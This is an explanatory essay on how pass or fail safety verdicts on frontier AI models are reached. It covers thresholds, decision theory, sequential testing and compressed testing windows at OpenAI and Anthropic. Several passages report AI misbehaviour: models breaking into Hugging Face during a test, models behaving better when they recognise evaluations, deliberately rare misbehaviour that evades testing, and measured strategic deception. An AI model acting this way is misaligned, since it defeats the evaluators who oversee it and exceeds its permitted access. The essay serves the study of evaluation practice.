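# How time pressure and team dynamics affect pass or fail verdicts in AI model safety evaluations

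## How a safety verdict on a frontier model is reached

A safety verdict is a judgment about whether an AI model meets a stated safety condition. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, need such a verdict before they release a model to the public or let their own staff use it widely. People reach the verdict by interpreting test results, usually in teams and often with a release date approaching. Psychologists have long studied how deadlines, tiredness and group discussion affect when people settle on an answer and how firmly they hold to it, but most of their experiments come from medicine, auditing, courts and the laboratory. The evidence on AI evaluation itself comes mainly from material published by developers, outside evaluators and journalists.

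### What developers test

Developers test a model's dangerous capabilities, its behaviour and the strength of its safeguards. Capability tests check whether the model could, for example, break into computer systems, carry out AI research unsupervised or help someone make a biological weapon. Behavioural tests check whether it tends, for instance, to deceive its users or take risky actions without permission. Safeguard tests check whether it refuses dangerous requests and whether an attacker can get around the refusal. Developers report a model's capabilities and safety tests in a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which the company released in February 2026, covers all three kinds of test in about two hundred pages and includes an account of the release decision.

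The model changes while it is being tested. Developers save versions of it during training, called snapshots, and Anthropic tested several snapshots of Opus 4.6. Some were "helpful-only" versions, which lack the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Different snapshots did best in different fields, so Anthropic used the highest score any of them reached. It could not do this for trials in which experts work with the model, because each trial takes days. Anthropic ran those trials on an earlier, unreleased helpful-only snapshot, then compared automated test scores to argue that this snapshot was about as capable as the released model.

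### Thresholds and rule-outs

A threshold is a level of capability or risk, set in a developer's policy, that triggers extra safeguards or a halt. Two thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy mattered most for Opus 4.6. A model crosses AI R&D-4 if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. It crosses CBRN-4 (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) if it can substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. Crossing a threshold does not in itself forbid release. For AI R&D-4, Anthropic must write a case before release that identifies the main risks from a model with misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them.

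No test measures abilities like these directly, so evaluators use easier tasks that a model with the dangerous ability could surely do. If a model fails such a task, evaluators can conclude that it lacks the ability and is below the threshold, a finding called a rule-out. If the model succeeds, they learn only that they can no longer use that task to rule the ability out. They need harder "rule-in" tests to establish that a model is above a threshold, and even then, under the policy in force for Opus 4.6, the final decision rested on the evidence as a whole.

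On one set of virology tasks, Anthropic treats a score under 50 percent as ruling out that a model has reached a lower threshold for biological weapons, and a score over 80 percent as evidence that it has. A score between the two, such as 65 percent, shows neither that the model is dangerous nor that it is safe.

Low scores leave room for doubt too, because they depend on how hard the testers try. In one task, Opus 4.6 had to speed up a piece of machine-learning code. With an experimental scaffold (the software around a model that gives it tools and organises its work), it made the code run 427 times faster, above Anthropic's limit of 300. This was more than double what the model achieved with the standard setup, so the standard result was below about 214, under the limit. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the counterpart of Anthropic's policy, OpenAI treats any one-time measurement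 of capability as a lower bound on what people may later get out of the model.

A verdict can be wrong in two ways. A false pass clears a model that does not meet the safety condition, which can put a dangerous model into use. A false fail rejects a model that does meet it, which leads to delay or unnecessary safeguards. Evaluators shift the balance between these errors through technical choices. For example, Anthropic took the best score from any snapshot, which makes a false pass less likely and a false fail more likely. OpenAI wants evaluations with high precision and high recall. Recall is the share of models over the threshold that the tests flag, and precision is the share of flagged models that are actually over it. Low recall can therefore lead to false passes, and low precision to false fails. Both measures are hard to calculate in practice because there are few frontier models and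 nobody knows for certain which of them were over the threshold.

A developer can also take on the heavier burden of showing that a model is safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) borrows the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk, from other safety-critical industries. A missing test result leaves a gap in that argument, which the developer has to fill. OpenAI says it is building towards safety cases and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

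### One verdict at Anthropic

Three specialist teams tested Opus 4.6 for particular capabilities and summarised their findings in a capability report. One team covered biology, another covered cybersecurity, and the third was a newly formed team called Takeoff Intel. The Alignment Stress Testing team, an internal group that had not written the report, then reviewed and criticised it. The report and the criticism went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of applying the policy, and to the chief executive, and these two made the decision.

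In practice, these stages overlapped because Anthropic collected evidence throughout from automated tests, trials with human participants, and attacks by outside experts. It consulted external experts on the final results, Takeoff Intel issued a final version of the report, and the stress-testing team commented again. Anthropic then released the model with its "AI Safety Level 3" protections, the third of its numbered tiers.

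The biological evidence shows how much interpretation went into the decision. In one trial, PhD-level experts used the model to write a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted the critical failures out of a possible 18. Fewer failures mean a more capable, and more worrying, model. The group using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures. In earlier rounds, Anthropic had treated an average below 4.5 as an important warning sign. After further analysis and talks with experts, it lowered the limit to 1.8 because it judged that this better reflects the obstacles people meet when they carry out a complex protocol in a real laboratory. The change made no difference to Opus 4.6, since 6.6 is above both limits, but it could matter for a later model that averages 3, which is below the old limit but above the new one.

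In another trial, twenty biology PhDs wrote plans for novel biological workflows, some with the model and some with only the internet. Those with the model scored about twice as high. But Anthropic had stated in advance that the result would count as crossing the threshold only if at least some participants fully succeeded, and the expert graders did not broadly agree that any plan was highly creative or likely to succeed. Anthropic concluded that the model was below CBRN-4, but said it could not rule out that level as clearly as it would have liked.

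### OpenAI's route

Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025, OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with two thresholds in each. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and "Critical" if it creates an unprecedented route to such harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Models need adequate safeguards before release if they reach High, and also during development if they reach Critical.

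Every model the framework covers first goes through automated tests with limits OpenAI set in advance. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide that the model has crossed a threshold, decide that it hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outsiders. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also examines a Safeguards Report and then recommends deployment, asks for more evidence on the safeguards, or finds them insufficient. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

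In Anthropic's account of Opus 4.6, a separate team challenges the report before the executives see it, whereas at OpenAI the group that scrutinises the evidence also recommends what to do. OpenAI is more explicit that a decision can be delayed, since the group can ask for more evidence at both stages. But OpenAI also wants the group's requests to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk, which gives its members a reason to ask for less. OpenAI may also lower its own requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that it says so publicly, that overall risk does not meaningfully rise and that its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's.

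It is unclear how closely OpenAI still follows the 2025 text of its framework. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In July, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), published by the technology site The Next Web, reported that the company was rewriting the framework by August. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, the staff who do this work, but OpenAI maintains that the team remains.

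OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it goes to outside users. One model may therefore need several verdicts. The post says the company "may" review its determinations with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas that review is a fixed step in the 2025 framework. OpenAI could have relaxed the requirement, or the blog post could just be worded less strictly.

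### Why judgment has replaced simple scoring

Both companies have always left room for judgment, but with Opus 4.6 Anthropic could no longer rely mainly on test scores. The model roughly reached the benchmark limits that Anthropic had set for a straightforward rule-out of AI R&D-4. It was also the first Claude model to cross the rule-out limits on all six tasks in a set of short computational biology tests. It saturated the company's existing cybersecurity tests, and the policy had no formal threshold for cybersecurity. Anthropic based its AI R&D-4 rule-out mainly on qualitative impressions of how the model handled long, complex work and on a staff survey. It called the case "more tenuous than for any previous model" and, as a precaution, prepared the kind of risk report that its policy requires for a model above the threshold.

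In the same month, Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its policy. It explains the change in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that it gave only to selected partners in April. Under the older versions, the central question was a yes-or-no one about whether a model needed the protections of a given level. Anthropic must still address whether a model has crossed its thresholds, but it now puts more weight on an overall assessment of risk. It publishes this assessment in regular Risk Reports and uses a new model's system card to explain how that model changes it. Where the company believes that its safeguards already keep a risk low, it may go into less detail on whether the model has crossed the threshold.

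Anthropic's description of the decision process also changed. In the newer summary, subject experts write up their findings, the company asks for internal feedback, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision. Anthropic does not mention the chief executive or the stress-testing team there, but they may still take part.

Evaluators also have to judge what a threshold means. One of the new thresholds concerns models that can "significantly help" capable groups to make novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic acknowledges that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already give such help because they make people more productive. It interprets the threshold as a much larger step, comparable to continuous access to a world-leading expert, and finds that the model falls below it. This interpretation is defensible, since a threshold that every recent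 model crosses would not distinguish between them. However, Anthropic settled on the interpretation while assessing a model whose verdict depended on it.

There is a good case for relying on judgment here. A developer that used only benchmark scores could not have reached a verdict on Opus 4.6 and AI R&D-4, because the tests could no longer rule out the ability but had not established it either. However, judgments are more easily affected by the conditions in which people make them. An impression of whether a model could do a researcher's job may differ between a Monday morning and a Friday night, while comparing a score with a limit set months earlier gives the same result at either time. Benchmark scores also depend on judgment, though less so, since someone had to choose the scaffold in the code-speed task and decide when to stop trying for a better score.

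### Direction, timing and firmness

Safety verdicts differ in timing and firmness as well as in direction (pass or fail). Timing is when the people responsible settle on a verdict, relative to the evidence they could still have obtained. Firmness is how confidently they state the verdict and how much new evidence it would take to reopen it.

OpenAI's verdict on a model called Astra became firmer without changing direction. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that, after a few days of results, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. This was a weaker claim than saying that Astra had reached it. On 1 September, after more evidence and further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* stated that the company now believed the model met the threshold. Anthropic's verdicts on automated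 AI research became less firm. It placed both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview below the relevant threshold, which its policy had redefined in between, but it was less confident in this conclusion for Mythos Preview than for any earlier model.

A hypothetical example further distinguishes these properties. Two teams, North and South, each have ten working days to test the same snapshot against the same threshold. By day three, both have five automated scores, all under the limits. North writes "pass", estimates a 2 percent chance that the model is over the threshold, and will reopen its verdict only if someone gets the model to perform the whole dangerous task. South tries another scaffold and waits for a trial with experts. On day nine it also writes "pass", but it estimates a 10 percent chance and notes that it would reopen its verdict if any score doubled. When an outside tester doubles one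 of the scores on day twelve, South reopens its verdict but North does not.

If the model is below the threshold, both teams were right and North saved six days. If it is above, both issued a false pass, and only South has resumed the work that could reveal the error. North's early verdict is only part of the problem, because even after passing the model on day three, North would have resumed work in response to the outside result if it had agreed to reopen on the same terms as South.

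Outsiders can usually tell from the release itself whether a real verdict was pass or fail, and developers now often say something about how firm it was. The timing of the verdict is much harder to learn. Anthropic's description of the decision on Opus 4.6 gives the order of the steps but not the day anyone decided. OpenAI was more exact about Astra in August, saying that it had reached its conclusion the night before.

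## How much evidence justifies a verdict, and when to stop testing

In the example of the two teams, North passed the model while estimating a 2 percent chance that it was over the threshold, and South passed it at 10 percent. Whether either figure is low enough depends on how much harm would come from wrongly passing a model and from wrongly failing one.

Let p be the probability that a model is unsafe, H the harm from a false pass, and D the cost of a false fail. A team that releases the model suffers H with probability p, so its expected loss is pH. A team that withholds it suffers D whenever the model was in fact safe, so its expected loss is (1 − p)D. Releasing is the better choice only if pH is smaller than (1 − p)D, which rearranges to:

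p < D / (D + H)

If a false pass is 99 times as bad as a false fail, the limit is 1 percent, and both North and South should have held the model back. At North's 2 percent, a release would be justified only if a false pass were less than 49 times as bad as a false fail, and at South's 10 percent, only if it were less than nine times as bad.

Medicine has used the same reasoning for decades. *The threshold model revisited* restates Pauker and Kassirer's model of the probability of disease at which a doctor should be indifferent between treating a patient and not treating. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives this probability as 1/(1 + benefit/harm), where the benefit is that of treating a sick patient and the harm is that of treating a healthy one. Withholding an AI model corresponds to treating a patient, so H replaces the benefit and D replaces the harm, and the two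 formulas are identical.

The same mathematics applies to AI, but the inputs are much less reliable. Doctors can usually take benefits and harms from published studies, whereas nobody has comparable data on what happens when a developer releases a dangerous frontier model. D is uncertain too, because it should include whatever users would have gained from a safe model during the delay. Someone who expects those gains to be large will accept a higher limit. *When Should Potentially False Research Findings Be Considered Acceptable?* similarly argues that people can accept a scientific finding with less certainty if acting on it would do much more good than harm. A developer bears much of D itself, while most of H would fall on other people, so a company that counted only its own losses would set the limit too high.

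Developers don't always put a number on p either. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic calls the catastrophic risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and says the risk from novel weapons is low "with substantial uncertainty". An outsider cannot compare these phrases with a limit of 1 percent or 0.1 percent.

### When another test is worth its cost

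A team can use the release condition to choose a verdict if it has to give one now, but usually it can also keep testing. A branch of mathematics deals with choosing when to act on observations that arrive one at a time, and *Optimal Stopping and Applications* traces it to the statistician Abraham Wald.

QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald's Problem*, a lecture with code, solves a version in which each further observation adds a fixed loss. The best policy has two cut-offs, one on each side of D/(D + H). The team passes the model if p is below the lower cut-off, fails it if p is above the upper one, and keeps testing in between. If either error carries a loss of 25 and each observation a loss of 1.25, the team should keep testing while p is between about 26 and 79 percent.

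The cut-offs move when the penalties for observations or errors change. In the lecture, doubling the penalty per observation reduces the average number of observations from 3.34 to 1.49 and makes decisions less accurate. Above a penalty of about 4.24 per observation, the middle zone disappears and the best policy is to decide at once. Doubling the penalty for a false pass instead lowers the bottom cut-off from about 26 to 12 percent. This reduces false passes from 9.5 to 3.5 percent of unsafe cases but raises false fails from 17.6 to 21.4 percent of safe ones.

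A release date affects the decision much like a rise in the cost of testing. On the last day the team can't practically gather more observations, so the middle zone, where it would keep testing, disappears. The team then has to compare p with D/(D + H), and can't pass the model merely because testing hasn't found a problem yet.

### Wald's test, run by run

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) describes the sequential probability ratio test, which compares two hypotheses after every observation and stops as soon as the evidence for one of them is strong enough. Wald developed the test to solve a problem that Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis had worked on at the US government's Statistical Research Group at Columbia University during the Second World War.

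Suppose that a team gives a model a long series of test scenarios, each of which ends either clean or in a failure. The team would accept a model that fails in 1 percent of runs and would not accept one that fails in 5 percent. It wants at most a 5 percent chance of each error. (The 1 percent here is how often the model misbehaves. The 1 percent in the release condition is the probability that the model is unsafe.)

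After each run the team updates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far at the 5 percent failure rate divided by their probability at the 1 percent rate. A failure is five times as likely at the higher rate, so it multiplies the ratio by 5. A clean run is 95 percent likely at the higher rate and 99 percent likely at the lower one, so it multiplies the ratio by about 0.96. If the error rates for false passes and false fails are both set at 5 percent, Wald's cut-offs are 19 (0.95/0.05) for a fail and 1/19 for a pass.

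The ratio falls below 1/19 after 72 clean runs in a row. Two failures push it above 19 if both come within the first eight runs, since two failures and six clean runs give 25 × 0.78, or 19.5. If the second failure comes on run nine, the ratio is 18.7 and testing continues. Each failure adds about 39 to the number of clean runs needed to bring the ratio below 1/19.

A test with a fixed number of runs would need 181 to keep both error rates under 5 percent. Wald's test needs roughly 110 on average if the model's failure rate is 1 percent, and fewer than 100 if it is 5 percent. According to QuantEcon, Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with equal or smaller error rates needs fewer observations on average under either hypothesis.

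The table shows what a team knows after various numbers of clean runs. The upper bound is the highest failure rate that would still produce that many clean runs in a row at least 5 percent of the time. The last two columns give p, the probability that the model fails at the unacceptable rate, for teams that initially put that probability at 10 percent and 50 percent.

| Clean runs, no failures | Ratio in favour of the acceptable rate | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | p, starting from 10% | p, starting from 50% |
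|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.3 to 1 | 13.9% | 4.6% | 30% |
| 40 | 5.2 to 1 | 7.2% | 2.1% | 16% |
| 72 | 19.5 to 1 | 4.1% | 0.6% | 4.9% |
| 112 | 101 to 1 | 2.6% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

If the deadline falls after 40 clean runs, the evidence favours the acceptable rate by about 5 to 1, but the results are still compatible with a failure rate as high as 7.2 percent. Even if p started at 10 percent, it is now 2.1 percent, which is above the 1 percent limit, so the team should not release the model.

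A model can also pass Wald's test without meeting the release condition. After 72 clean runs, a team that started at 50 percent is down to 4.9 percent, and it needs 112 clean runs to get just under the limit. The test controls how often a team makes each error, while the release condition also depends on what the team believed beforehand and how bad each error would be.

### Behaviour too rare to show up

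Some behaviour is dangerous even at rates far below 1 percent. If a model does something dangerous in an average of 1 in 10,000 runs, a team that does 1,000 runs has about a 9.5 percent chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.9999^1,000). The team would need about 30,000 runs for a 95 percent chance. After n runs with no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, so 1,000 clean runs are compatible with a rate as high as 0.3 percent, thirty times the true rate in this example.

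*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that test sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use handle billions a day. A model that fails once in 10,000 queries would fail about 100,000 times in a billion.

Asking the same question many times can reveal failures that a single answer misses. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When they took only the single most predictable answer to each request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For the most resistant model, Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B at first,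 but less safe after 1,000 samples per request. The percentages don't transfer to frontier models, because the models tested are far weaker and an automated judge decided what counted as harmful. But frontier models also produce their answers partly at random, so the same caution applies to them.

Brute-force testing takes many samples, so both groups looked for shortcuts. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by adjusting its internal activity, then sample answers from that version. They weight each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it, relative to the unsafe version. Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful answer one time in ten, and the original would give each of these answers a thousandth as often. In 500 samples, about 50 answers will be harmful, each with a weight of 1/1,000. Adding those weights and dividing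 by 500 gives an estimated rate of one in 10,000 for the original. The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack.

Jones and colleagues estimate the probability that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour, then use the ten highest probabilities to project how the worst case grows as the number of queries rises. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all their settings, forecasts of the worst query's risk were too low 34 percent of the time. Accuracy within a factor of ten may be enough to show that a model is far from a limit, but not to settle a close case.

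### Dependent and unrepresentative runs

These calculations assume the runs are independent and resemble the situations the verdict is about. If the runs are not independent, the team has less evidence than it thinks. Suppose the 72 clean runs consist of six prompts run twelve times each, and the model always responds to a given prompt the same way. The team then has six pieces of evidence. A model that fails on 5 percent of prompts would have a 74 percent chance of passing, compared with 2.5 percent if all 72 runs had been independent.

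Real models fall between these extremes. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, therefore estimate a separate probability for each prompt and update it each time they run that prompt. This accounts for variation between runs of the same prompt. They still treat the prompts as independent, which they describe as a practical starting point.

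More runs may not help at all if they are unrepresentative. Angell and colleagues found that innocently rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. An attacker who studies the model and adapts would break that assumption, and so would a model that behaved better when it recognised a test. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview for unspoken awareness of being tested and for the ability to take an action deliberately but very rarely. A model with the second ability could misbehave too rarely for a test of ordinary size to catch it.

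### Looking at the results along the way

Repeated checking can also raise the chance of passing a model that should fail. Suppose a team wants at most a 5 percent chance of passing a model whose true failure rate is 5 percent. It could require 59 clean runs, at most one failure in 93 runs, or at most two in 124. Each plan meets that limit if the team chooses it in advance and sticks to it. But suppose the team plans on 59 runs, sees a failure, extends the test to 93 and, if the model still hasn't passed, extends it again to 124. A model with a 5 percent failure rate then has three chances to pass, and a 9.3 percent chance of passing overall.

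If a researcher tests accumulating data five times at equal intervals, using a 5 percent significance threshold each time and stopping at the first significant result, the chance of a false positive is about 14 percent. Five independent tests would raise it to 23 percent, but here each test includes the earlier data. With unlimited tests, a false positive becomes certain (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026, *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*).

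Teams that stop testing at the first reassuring result will produce more false passes, while attack specialists who stop at the first alarming one will produce more false fails. Someone waiting to announce a release has a reason to stop after a reassuring result, though I know of no count of how often this happens.

The simplest remedy is to fix the number of runs in advance and ignore interim results. But a team that sees an alarming failure on the third run can't reasonably ignore it. Clinical trials allow interim checks but set a stricter significance threshold for each one. Under a common scheme by the statistician Stuart Pocock, a threshold of about 1.6 percent at each of five checks keeps the overall false positive rate at 5 percent. The researchers must decide on the number of checks beforehand.

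Newer "anytime-valid" methods remove that restriction, and they can be understood as a series of bets. A tester starts with one unit of money and bets on each run that the model is worse than claimed. The odds are fair, so if the claim is true, no strategy has an expected profit, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20, however often the tester checks the results and whenever they stop. Reaching 20 units is therefore evidence against the claim at the 5 percent level.

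Wald's likelihood ratio is a bet of this kind. If the true failure rate is 1 percent, the 1 percent of runs that fail multiply the ratio by 5, the other 99 percent multiply it by about 0.96, and the average multiplier is exactly 1. Wald's cut-off of 19 is an approximation, and the strict guarantee requires 20. Using 20 makes little difference in the worked example. A pass takes 73 clean runs instead of 72, and two failures lead to a fail verdict only if they come within seven runs instead of eight.

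The guarantee is weaker when the tester has to estimate the likelihood ratio. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes E-valuator, a method that checks a model's work step by step and raises an alarm when this ratio gets too high. Its users estimate the ratio from a sample of earlier cases, so the guarantee holds only with high probability over the choice of that sample.

There is a serious argument that repeated looks do no harm. The probability p depends on the results and the starting estimate, not on the team's plans for stopping. If starting estimates are accurate, fewer than 1 percent of the models that teams release at a p below 1 percent will be unsafe, no matter how often the teams looked. Kher and colleagues rely on this reasoning when they use earlier results to choose the next prompt. On two benchmarks of multi-step tasks, their method needed 43 to 44 percent fewer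 runs than spreading the runs evenly. On a benchmark of 100 harmful requests it saved little, because the model responded to nearly all of them in the same way.

The argument is correct, but its result depends heavily on the starting estimate. A team that starts from 1 percent instead of 10 percent meets the 1 percent release condition after a single clean run. An error rate guarantee doesn't depend on a starting estimate, so it is a useful check on a team that wants to release.

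### Why a fail can come early and a pass can't

Zhou and colleagues apply the betting method to testers who hunt for weaknesses by choosing each new case in light of earlier results. They define a failure mode as a group of inputs that makes up at least a set share of all inputs and on which the model's average score is below a required level. The tester can declare a failure mode as soon as the bet against the model succeeds. To declare a pass, the tester must first set a budget, which is the number of cases within which the search should find a failure mode if one exists. Zhou and colleagues prove that, before the budget runs out, any method that limits wrong passes to 5 percent also grants deserved passes at most 5 percent of the time, because the tester might still find the weakness on the next case.

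Wald's test can give a pass early because it compares two fixed failure rates, and every run provides evidence about both. A search for an unknown weakness doesn't work this way. With less time, testers can still fail a model early if they find a weakness, but they can pass it sooner only by accepting a less demanding search.

The verdict also depends on how testers choose their cases. In simulations with science questions, Zhou and colleagues planted a weakness in chemistry. A tester who knew the weakness was in chemistry needed only 15 to 25 cases to find it, while testers who followed a preset plan often passed the faulty model. They then tested a real system that extracts facts about patients' social circumstances from clinical notes. Its overall agreement with human annotators was 88 percent, so it would have passed the 83 percent requirement on its average, but its accuracy in individual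 categories ranged from 58 to 100 percent. The adaptive tester concentrated on the weak categories and found that the system failed.

### The order in which results arrive

Once all the results are in, their order should not affect the verdict, because likelihood ratios multiply to the same product in any order. People may still give early results more weight (a primacy effect). But a deadline can end testing early, and the missing evidence then tends to be of a particular kind.

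Automated scores generally come first because a developer can start the tests as soon as it has a snapshot of the model. OpenAI's framework also puts automated tests ahead of laboratory studies and outside assessments. Trials with experts take days each. Outside evaluators must first get access, and Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators with more time can design tests for the particular model, fix faults in them and run them again. Some findings about GPT-4 took two months. Developers rarely publish the date of each result, so this order is partly inferred from how the tests work.

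Late results about capability are more likely to be bad news than early ones. When a team judges a model by its best score so far, another scaffold or a more skilled tester can raise that score but can't lower it. Other late evidence can be reassuring, as Anthropic's staff survey was for Opus 4.6.

A pending result can be worth waiting for even when p is already below the release limit. Suppose automated tests have brought p down to 0.5 percent, with D at 1 and H at 99. Releasing now has an expected loss of 0.005 × 99, or about 0.50. A pending expert trial would flag 80 percent of unsafe models and 5 percent of safe ones. If the team waits and follows the trial's result, its expected loss is 0.10 from false passes and 0.05 from false fails, a total of 0.15. The trial therefore reduces the expected loss by 0.35, about a third of D, the loss from a false fail. If D represents a ten-week delay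 and the loss grows evenly with time, the team should be willing to wait about three and a half weeks.

The model may also change during testing. Suppose a team has 40 clean runs on an earlier snapshot and 32 on the final one. Together, these make the 72 that Wald's test requires. But the 32 runs on the final snapshot favour the acceptable rate by only 3.7 to 1, and the earlier runs count only to the extent that the two versions behave alike. Further training between the snapshots might have changed the behaviour being tested.

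Testing new snapshots can also become a way of retesting until one passes. If a team tests five unsafe snapshots in turn, each with a 5 percent chance of a false pass, the chance that at least one passes is 23 percent. The chance is higher if the team trains each new snapshot to do well on the tests that the last one failed. Counting the highest capability score from any snapshot, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.6, guards against this.

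For Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports results from the final snapshot unless it states otherwise. But after a 24-hour review, its staff began using an early version widely on 24 February, six weeks before the system card came out. The verdict on internal use therefore applied to an earlier version than the one tested for most of the published results.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that outside evaluators keep stable access to one version of a model even after the developer updates it, so that others can repeat their tests. This makes the results easier to check, but it doesn't show that they apply to the version the developer releases. A developer that freezes the model early gives its testers more time but has to hold back later improvements. If it keeps training, slow tests will either cover an older version or finish after the release date.

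## How long evaluators get before a release

The testing window is the time between an evaluator's first access to a model and the date findings are due. A slow test finishes before a release only if the window is long enough. Developers rarely publish its length. Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's windows comes from staff and testers who spoke to newspapers anonymously, and in some cases the company replied. Anthropic has published at least one start date in a system card.

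### OpenAI's windows from GPT-4 to o3

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had six months with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, but only days with o3, a reasoning model soon to be released. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* reports that, according to one person who knew the GPT-4 tests, dangerous capabilities were discovered two months into testing.

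A one-week test of GPT-4 would have ended about seven weeks before that discovery. Other models may not need two months. GPT-4's testers had to work out how to examine a model more capable than its predecessors, whereas a later team can use an existing test to look for the same capability on its first day. The two months are therefore a rough guide to how long it takes to find something nobody has a test for yet, and the figure comes from one unnamed person's recollection. Windows Central reports that testers had "up to" six months, so some may have had less.

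The testing period for GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, is better established because someone at the company confirmed it. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported, in an article republished by the Sun Journal, that testers had compressed their evaluations into one week to meet the launch date. Three people told the newspaper that members of the safety team felt pressure to hurry, and one of them said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began.

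A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, agreed that the tests took one week and that the timing was "squeezed", but said a week was enough to complete them. The team began dry runs a few weeks before the launch, and it spent hundreds of thousands of dollars booking human evaluators in several cities so that they could start as soon as the model arrived. In April the team member had also agreed with the company's leaders that if the tests showed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

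The fallback plan probably mattered more to the verdict than the party did, though the party has had more attention. The plan lowered D, the loss from a false fail, because failing the new version would have meant launching a somewhat older one instead of cancelling. If H is 99 and the plan cuts D from 1 to 0.2, the highest acceptable probability that the model is unsafe falls from 1 percent to 0.2 percent. The team can then fail the model on weaker evidence. The party shows that OpenAI's leaders expected a pass. The employees who complained also expected one, by the Post's account, and nobody has claimed that the party changed a result.

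Even with preparation, the team warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results. OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", acknowledged that the launch had been stressful, and promised more time in future. If the Financial Times was right about o3, OpenAI broke that promise in less than a year.

The number of days o3's testers had is uncertain. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that evaluators sometimes got less than a week for new models. Windows Central gives the same figure for o3, but infers it from speculation that OpenAI would release the model the following week.

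The people who spoke to the Financial Times also criticised the testing methods, and The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports two of their complaints. OpenAI had committed to specialised misuse tests, which involve fine-tuning a model (training it further on chosen data) to see what an attacker could teach it, but it had done this only with older, less capable models. Testers also worked on snapshots of models that OpenAI was still developing, which a former technical employee called bad practice.

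OpenAI replied that it had automated some of its tests and could spend less time on them. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that the snapshots were nearly identical to the final models and that no standard requires fine-tuning. OpenAI defended the shorter window but did not deny it, so the reported drop from months to days is probably real. The comparison still exaggerates the change in thoroughness, because GPT-4's testers spent part of their six months inventing methods that o3's testers could reuse.

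### What outside evaluators report

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic gave late snapshots of the model to two outside organisations, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests how models behave. AISI's access began on 22 September, according to its contribution to Anthropic's system card. The card came out the same month, so AISI had at most seven working days. Apollo's contribution doesn't include a start date. Charnock and colleagues write in one passage that both organisations had less than a week and in another that they had one week. They also give one week for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.

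AISI described its work as a "preliminary exploration" with "early findings", and Apollo also called its findings preliminary. A few days were still enough to find that, in AISI's scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 remarked without prompting that it might be in an evaluation 16.6 percent of the time, compared with 3.5 percent for Sonnet 4 and 1.6 percent for Opus 4.1. Apollo measured strategic deception at 0 percent for Sonnet 4.5 and up to 12 percent for the comparison models, but it could not rule out that Sonnet 4.5 deceived less partly because it recognised the tests.

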